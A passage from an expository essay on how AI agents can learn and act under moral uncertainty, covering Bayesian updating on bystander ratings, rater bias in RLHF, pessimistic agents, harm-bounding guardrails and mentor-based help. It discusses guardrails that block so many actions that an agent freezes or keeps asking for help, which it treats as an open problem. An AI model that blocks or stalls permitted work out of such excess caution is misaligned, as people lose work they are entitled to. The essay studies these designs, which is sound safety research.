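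This method, called tempered updating, also slightly violates the rule that an agent's expected future credence must equal its present one. With $w = 0.5$ and even credences, the agent expects approval with probability 0.55. Approval would raise its credence in U to 0.620, and disapproval would lower it to 0.348. Its expected credence after a rating is therefore 0.498, so an agent that plans with these credences expects a rating to move it slightly towards D, which is a small version of the flaw behind Cake or Death.

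In Grünwald and van Ommen's experiment, a power of about 0.4 restored good predictions. Their algorithm chooses the power from the data. Treating the power as another unknown in Bayes' theorem did not solve the problem. Jewson reviews other ways to choose it, including methods designed to make a stated 95 per cent range contain the truth in 95 per cent of repeated samples.

But with only two theories, a lower power doesn't change which one the agent eventually favours. When bystanders approve 60 per cent of the time and $w$ is 0.1, the odds on U after 100 ratings are only 2.4 to one. After 1,000 ratings they are 6,200 to one again. Tempering gives the designer more time to notice the mistake, but it also slows the agent's learning when the theories are sound.

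Collecting more ratings does not remove a bias that the raters share. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) observes that RLHF usually treats disagreement as noise around a fixed preference, so that the average of enough ratings approaches that preference. The paper considers the alternative that the raters' own state changes their judgements. If a long shift makes every rater harsher, for example, hiring more raters on the same shift would make the estimate more precise without correcting for the harshness.

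Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, examined two datasets of human ratings and found a systematic bias among raters who gave inconsistent answers. Leaving out the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's judgement about harm for 18.6 per cent of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. Random inconsistency would have tended to cancel out.

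Consistent ratings aren't enough either, because each rater may be judging something different. Ghafouri and colleagues note that one rater may always take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. A bystander's "approve" could likewise mean that an act was right, kind or merely excusable.

### Evidence that the agent selects

An agent decides which acts people get to judge. Choosing the data in this way may seem to bias its conclusions, but Bayes' theorem allows for it if the choices depend only on past data and chance. Let $h_t$ be the record before step $t$ and $\pi(a_t\mid h_t)$ the probability that the agent then chooses $a_t$. If the theories agree about how the world changes, the probability of the whole record under theory $u$ is proportional to

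$$\prod_t \pi(a_t\mid h_t)\,P(r_t\mid s_t,a_t,u).$$

The factors $\pi(a_t\mid h_t)$ are the same for every theory, so they cancel when the agent compares theories. A posterior sampler can therefore use the ordinary update, even though its draws determine what it observes.

A simple average does not have this protection. Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017) prove in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* that if an agent returns more often to options that have done well, each option's average result tends to be too low. Suppose two acts each win approval half the time. The agent tries each once, then repeats the one that did better, or the first if they tie. The first act's average approval is as follows.

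| First reactions | Probability | Expected average for the first act |
|---|---|---|
| The first act wins approval | 0.5 | 0.75, after a second trial |
| Both acts meet disapproval | 0.25 | 0.25, after a second trial |
| Only the second act wins approval | 0.25 | 0, with no second trial |

Overall, the expected average is 0.4375 instead of 0.5. This is because further trials correct a lucky start, but the agent may never try again after an unlucky one. Nie and colleagues extend their result to Thompson sampling. A researcher who compared moral practices by their average approval in such an agent's records could therefore underestimate them all. A Bayesian estimate avoids this bias on average over the prior, but not necessarily for every approval rate.

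The factors cancel only if the selection depends only on what is in the record. Suppose that D is right and 30 per cent of bystanders approve of a broken promise. Everyone who approves presses the button, but only a quarter of those who disapprove do. Approvals then make up $0.3/(0.3+0.175)$, or 63 per cent, of the recorded reactions. An agent that ignores the bystanders who don't press it will become nearly certain of U. It should record silence as a third reaction and include its probability in the likelihood.

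When both theories mispredict approval, the agent's choice of acts can also keep it from settling on either theory. Suppose each theory predicts 80 per cent approval for the act it recommends and 30 per cent for the other act, and the agent follows whichever theory it considers more probable. Suppose also that bystanders approve of half of what it does, whichever act it chooses. While the agent follows U, approval falls short of U's prediction and the evidence favours D. Once it switches to D, the evidence favours U, so it keeps switching for as long as it runs. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto, 2019) studies agents of this general type, whose actions sometimes never settle.

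If polite bystanders instead approve 60 per cent of the time, the evidence favours whichever theory the agent is following. The agent becomes nearly certain of one theory, and which one depends on early luck. Two identical agents in the same town could therefore adopt opposite ethics, each with a long record of favourable ratings.

### Zero credences and overconfident predictions

Bayes' theorem can't raise a credence of zero, because any likelihood multiplied by zero is zero. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006) prove in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* that, under certain conditions, the posterior concentrates around the hypotheses closest to the true distribution of the data, among those the prior allows. A theory the designer gave zero credence will never be among them, however well it would have predicted the data.

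Evidence can raise a tiny credence, but not a credence of zero. Suppose a theory correctly predicts 60 per cent approval and starts at odds of one to a million against U, which predicts 80 per cent. Its log odds rise by 0.105 per rating on average, so it reaches even odds with U after about 132 ratings. Starting at one to a trillion would only double that number. A designer should therefore give some credence to every theory that might be right, at least where the theories predict different ratings.

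A likelihood of zero is equally final. If a strict version of D assigns zero probability to anyone approving of a broken promise, one accidental press of the button permanently rules out that version. Jewson traces this to the penalty that Bayes' theorem applies to predictions, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the theory assigned to what happened. This penalty grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. Some statisticians use a milder penalty, but they then have to decide how heavily to weight it against the prior.

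Theories that predict few errors can also gain credence for reasons unrelated to ethics. Suppose that U and D agree that an agent may break a lunch appointment to save a life. U predicts that 99 per cent of bystanders will approve. D, paired with a more cautious assumption about bystanders, predicts 80 per cent. Ten approvals multiply the odds on U by

$$\left(\frac{0.99}{0.80}\right)^{10}\approx 8.4.$$

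The agent has moved strongly towards U because of a case in which the theories agree. If they disagree in the next case, the agent will follow U. A single disapproval would divide the odds by 20, but U still gains on average as long as bystanders disapprove less than about 6.6 per cent of the time. Pairing both theories with the same range of error rates fixes this, because ten approvals in the case where they agree then leave the odds unchanged.

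Comparisons may also fail to distinguish high stakes from low error. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) proves that comparing pairs of responses can't determine both the average reward and its spread. A difference of 1 point with a spread of 1 produces the same choices as a difference of 10 points with a spread of 10, but an agent that follows MEC would treat the second difference as ten times as important. Also asking whether each response exceeds two fixed standards is enough to determine both the average and the spread.

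### How long a prior lasts

When the data do separate the theories, the prior matters less as more data accumulate. Suppose the ratings favour U by a likelihood ratio of 20 to 1. An agent with a prior credence of 0.5 in U reaches 0.95, while one that started at 0.05 reaches only 0.51. If further ratings raise the ratio to 2,000 to 1, the two agents reach 0.9995 and 0.991. Repeating the calculation with several priors, a form of sensitivity analysis, shows whether a conclusion depends mainly on the data.

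Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, found something similar in trained reward models. Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model. They built some from Llama and others from Gemma, trained them all on the same ratings, and had them score one-word answers to a prompt asking for the greatest thing ever. The Llama versions scored words about achievement and independence, such as "freedom", relatively highly, while the Gemma versions favoured words about relationships, such as "love". The original language models already differed in the same way.

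With one set of about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed early in training and then stopped closing. In other runs, about 100,000 comparisons removed most of it but did not close the gap between those models and one built from a third model, Qwen. Two reward models that other researchers had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons still differed greatly, perhaps because their training method was designed to preserve more of the original model.

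None of these models updates by Bayes' theorem, so a language model's initial tendencies are only loosely comparable to a prior. Those tendencies are also harder to inspect than two credences that a designer has written down. A team that trains an ethical agent on ratings could repeat the training with several different starting language models and check whether the resulting judgements agree.

### When moral views change

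All these calculations assume that the raters' views stay the same. Suppose that bystanders approve of 80 per cent of broken promises for the first 100 ratings, then come to value promises more and approve of only 30 per cent. After the first 100 ratings, the agent's odds on U are typically about $e^{53}$ to one, and it needs about 92 ratings under the new views to return to even odds. If the change came after 1,000 ratings, it would need about 917.

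An agent can adapt faster by gradually forgetting old evidence. If it raises its odds to the power 0.95 before each update, the odds on U level off at around 43,000 to one, and about 13 ratings under the new views bring them back to even. But it can never become much more certain than that, and a short-lived shift in the raters' views can change its ethics almost as easily as a lasting one.

Whether the agent should follow the new views depends on why they changed. If its credence in a theory measures public support, recent ratings are the relevant ones. If its credence is the probability that the theory is true, the agent has to judge whether people have become better or worse at recognising what is right. Forgetting old ratings amounts to assuming that recent opinion is more reliable.

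Some changes in raters' answers may not reflect moral learning. Ghafouri and colleagues cite a classic 1964 study of public opinion, in which people's answers to the same political questions at different times were only weakly related. Many people apparently had no stable opinions. Repeating some questions would help the agent recognise such raters, but it would not show whether a lasting change was an improvement.

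Two possible histories predict exactly the same ratings, 80 per cent approval followed by 30. In one, U is right, and people recognised this at first but later became too attached to rules. In the other, D is right, and people were careless about promises at first but later learned better. However many ratings the agent collects, its odds between these two histories will stay the same as in its prior.

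## Choosing cautiously when a mistake cannot be undone

An agent has to act even when ratings can't settle which theory is right, and it can't undo some of its actions. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that this is dangerous for any agent that explores enough to do well in every possible environment, including a posterior sampler.

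### Why trying everything ends badly

The result concerns asymptotic optimality. An agent is asymptotically optimal if, in any environment a computer could simulate, its expected future reward eventually approaches the best it could still get. A weaker version requires only that the average gap shrink to zero, and posterior sampling over all such environments achieves this. Both versions compare the agent only with what is still achievable from its present position, so an agent stuck in a trap, where every action is equally bad, counts as optimal.

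Most research on exploration rules out traps, but Cohen and colleagues allow them. They assume "No Heaven", meaning that no course of action in the true environment leads to near-maximal rewards for ever. Under that assumption, an asymptotically optimal agent must keep trying everything. Suppose an agent tries something 100 times and then gives it up for good. Some possible environment fits all its observations but would give the maximum reward for ever after the 101st attempt. The agent would do badly there, so it isn't asymptotically optimal.

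If the agent keeps trying an action that has a 1 per cent chance of destroying it each time, its chance of surviving 500 attempts is $0.99^{500}$, or about 0.7 per cent. The agent will therefore be destroyed eventually unless it becomes unable to destroy itself, which Cohen and colleagues call being incapacitated. Under the weaker standard, its opportunities to destroy itself need only become rare. The theorem holds for any event, so it also applies to killing a person.

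The theorem does not apply to a sampler that considers only theories U and D, because the sampler stops trying an act once the evidence rules out the theory that recommends it. The sampler may still make a fatal mistake before then.

A Bayes-optimal agent may also stop exploring. In one of Cohen and colleagues' examples, a safe action always gives a reward of 0.5, and a second action gives 0 until some unknown date and 1 from then on. The agent assigns a probability of one half to that date never coming. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second action once at the start raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that the date will never come rises to 102/103. Another attempt is then worth at most 0.455, so the agent gives up and may miss a large reward.

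Their own agent, Mentee, leaves exploration to a mentor, a person or trusted program that can choose actions for it. They tested it on a ten-by-ten grid where each square had a 0.2 chance of being a trap that gave a reward of −30 for ever. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Mentee deferred to it on about 7 per cent of steps and, averaged over 20 runs, earned more than either the mentor or a posterior sampler, which explored until it fell into a trap. Mentee is safe only while exploring, because when it acts on its own beliefs it can still walk into a disaster that those beliefs fail to predict.

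### Assuming the worst

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, try to prevent such disasters. Their agent ranks its models of the world by posterior probability and keeps the most probable ones until together they hold more than a fraction $\beta$ of the total. It then follows the policy

$$\arg\max_\pi \min_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}^\beta} V_\nu^\pi,$$

where $\mathcal{M}^\beta$ is the set of models it kept and $V_\nu^\pi$ is the expected reward of policy $\pi$ if model $\nu$ is true. In other words, it picks the policy with the best worst case.

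The agent uses posterior sampling only to decide when to ask for help. It samples a model of the world and a model of the mentor, then calculates how much reward the mentor would get in that world. The mentor chooses the next action if this reward exceeds the agent's own worst case by more than a random margin, or if the agent's worst case is zero, the lowest possible reward.

Cohen and Hutter prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause an event that has not happened before. Let $\mu_E$ be a copy of the true world in which all rewards stop once event $E$ happens. Until then, the copy and the true world predict the same observations, so no evidence can favour one over the other. As long as the agent keeps $\mu_E$ in its set, causing $E$ has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent does something else or asks. The probability that it never causes $E$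 first is at least

$$1 - \frac{1-\beta}{w(\mu_E)},$$

where $w(\mu_E)$ is the prior probability of the copy. The designer doesn't have to describe $E$ or even think of it, provided the agent's models are complex enough to detect it.

This guarantee can require extreme pessimism. If $w(\mu_E)$ is 0.001, an agent with $\beta = 0.99$ has no guarantee, and a 99 per cent guarantee requires $\beta = 0.99999$. The true world must also be among the agent's models. Computing the posterior is intractable in general, and the mentor itself may cause the event. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor and asks less and less often, but they can't say how long this takes.

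The guarantee also covers good events, so an agent whose mentor had always gone along with some accepted injustice might never be the first to refuse.

### A bound on the probability of harm

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) apply similar reasoning to single actions in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* They imagine a committee in which one unknown member has the correct theory. A majority vote could overrule that member, but if the committee adopts the highest estimate of harm that any member gives, it can't underestimate the true risk. Since some theories are much less plausible than others, the posterior determines which members' estimates count.

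The simpler result assumes that observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution, that no two theories predict the same distribution, and that the true theory has a positive prior. For a proposed action, the method multiplies each theory's posterior probability by the probability of harm it predicts, and picks the theory with the largest product. After enough data, though the result doesn't specify how much, that theory's predicted probability of harm is at least as high as the true probability.

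An agent that chooses its own actions affects what it observes, so its observations aren't independent. For this case, Bengio and colleagues rank the theories by posterior probability and keep each one that holds at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined probability of itself and those above it. Let $\tau^*$ be the true theory, $P(\tau^*)$ its prior probability and $I^\alpha$ the set of theories kept. If $\alpha < \delta P(\tau^*)$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

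$$P(\text{harm} \mid \tau^*) \le \max_{\tau \in I^\alpha} P(\text{harm} \mid \tau)$$

for every action at every time. This works because evidence rarely discredits a true theory. The chance that its posterior ever falls below $\delta$ times its prior is at most $\delta$. A true theory with a prior of 0.2, for example, has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever falling below 0.01.

This version allows several theories to predict the same observations, so it suits the agent whose ratings left U with a weight of 0.75 and V, which also counts animals, with a weight of 0.25. With $\alpha = 0.05$, the agent keeps both theories and checks what V implies before it leaves an injured dog.

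Bengio and colleagues tested both rules on a game with ten actions. Each action had ten yes-or-no features, and a hidden list determined which features earned reward. There were 1,024 possible lists, all equally likely at the start. A reward above a set limit made the game explode. Each game lasted up to 25 steps, and a guardrail blocked any action whose estimated chance of causing an explosion exceeded a threshold.

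Across 10,000 games, the results depended heavily on $\alpha$. With $\alpha$ near 1, the guardrail for dependent data rarely blocked anything, and explosions were frequent. With $\alpha$ near 0, it blocked almost everything, so there were few explosions but rewards were low. At intermediate values, it performed much like a guardrail that averaged the risk over the posterior. The guardrail for independent data, whose assumptions the game violated, was about as conservative as the one for dependent data with a low $\alpha$. Even a guardrail that used the true theory allowed many explosions when the threshold was 0.1, because 25 actions that each carry a 10 per cent risk have a 93 per cent chance of causing an explosion.

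The theorem helps to explain the extreme caution. Each list has a prior of 1/1,024, so there is a guarantee only if $\alpha$ is below 1/1,024. Because all the lists are equally likely at first, an $\alpha$ that small makes the guardrail start from the worst case across all of them. The agent played well only at settings that had no guarantee.

### Three rules, three choices

Suppose a dying scientist made an agent promise to burn her private notebooks, but a few pages describe a treatment that could help patients. The agent has a credence of 0.6 in theory U and 0.4 in theory D. It can't undo publishing or burning the notebooks. It can also lock them away to postpone the decision, but the delay is a minor wrong under both theories. The two theories' scores are on a common scale.

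| Option | U | D | Expected score | Worst score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish everything | 10 | −20 | −2 | −20 |
| Publish the medical pages and burn the rest | 8 | −6 | 2.4 | −6 |
| Lock the notebooks away | −1 | −2 | −1.4 | −2 |
| Burn everything | −10 | 0 | −6 | −10 |

A posterior sampler publishes everything with probability 0.6 and burns everything with probability 0.4, which averages −3.6. Under MEC, the agent publishes the medical pages. A pessimistic agent with $\beta = 0.95$ keeps both theories in its set and locks the notebooks away.

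Locking the notebooks away can also be best under MEC if the agent expects to learn more. If it will soon learn for certain which theory is right, waiting has an expected value of 0.6 × (10 − 1) + 0.4 × (0 − 2) = 4.6. The pessimistic agent would lock them away even if it expected to learn nothing.

Like the risk-averse planner in Lavaland, the pessimistic agent needs a common zero point, because it would publish the medical pages if all of D's scores were 20 higher.

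The cut-off at $\beta$ can also make the pessimistic agent reckless. It locks the notebooks away when its credence in U is 0.94, but at 0.96 it drops D and publishes everything, even if the utility of doing so under D is −1,000. In that case, an agent using MEC would publish only the medical pages, because the expected loss under D from publishing the rest, 0.04 × 1,000, outweighs any possible gain under U.

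*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes agents that don't average over some of their uncertainty. Instead, they consider a set of admissible possibilities without giving each a probability, and choose the policy with the best worst case. If U and D were both in that set, a shift in credence from 0.94 to 0.96 wouldn't remove D, but no other theory in the set would lose influence merely for being improbable either.

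### When every option is forbidden

If a guardrail blocks any option that at least one plausible theory scores below zero, it blocks all four. When this happened in Bengio and colleagues' experiment, the game ended. Here, the agent does nothing and the notebooks stay on the shelf. That amounts to locking them away, which is the only option that both theories score below zero.

Considering more theories makes this paralysis more likely. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a guardrail that estimates the probability that an action violates at least one plausible interpretation of a safety rule or moral injunction. If an action has an independent 5 per cent chance of violating each of ten interpretations, that probability is about 40 per cent. Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution as an open problem, since some simple theories that fit all the data may still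 imply that harmless actions are harmful.

One solution is to compare each option with doing nothing. The guardrail in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) withholds a prediction only if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm, relative to abstaining, by a set amount or more. If abstaining led to harm with probability 0.6 and acting with probability 0.3, this guardrail would let the agent act, while one that capped the probability of harm at 0.1 would block it. But the comparison makes abstaining permissible by definition, which conflicts with any ethical theory on which leaving patients untreated is gravely wrong.

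The agent can also ask for help. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) discusses a pessimistic imitator, which takes each action with the lowest probability that any plausible model of its demonstrator gives it, and uses the remaining probability to ask for help. If one model predicts that the demonstrator will always publish and another that they will always burn, both actions get zero probability and the agent always asks. Normally, it would soon learn from the answers which model is right.

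Cohen and Hutter's agent likewise asks for help when its worst case is zero. They prove that this happens only finitely often, but they assume that true rewards always stay above some positive minimum, so experience refutes any model that predicts zero reward. Experience might never refute an ethical theory under which every option is wrong, because the theory could predict the same reactions from bystanders as its rivals. An agent that applied the rule to such a theory could keep asking for help forever.

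Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) prove a stronger guarantee in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*. They begin with a choice between two unfamiliar actions, one leading to heaven and the other to hell. No agent can reliably choose well without more information, so their agent asks a mentor for help whenever a situation is unlike those it has seen. Its average regret and its rate of asking both approach zero over time. They measure regret against what the mentor would have earned from the same start, so an agent that ends up in hell can't count as successful.

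The agent may learn very slowly. If it needs $n$ numbers to describe a situation, the bound on average regret shrinks roughly as $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$ over $T$ steps. With ten numbers, running the agent a thousand times as long reduces the bound by only about 27 per cent. The proof also assumes that what the agent learns in one situation carries over to similar ones. Two promises can look almost identical except that keeping one would leave a child to drown, so the measure of similarity has to reflect what matters morally.

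A mentor may also be unsure which theory is right, and several mentors may disagree. The agent in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) can have several mentors. It normally maximises expected reward, but it hands over to a mentor when its estimate of future value falls too low, and at random times, which become rarer. The design is meant to prevent anything that all the mentors would avoid. If one mentor followed U and the other D, the design would not rule out publishing the notebooks or burning them. At the random times, the agent also picks its mentor at random, so a draw between U and D could again decide what happens to the notebooks.
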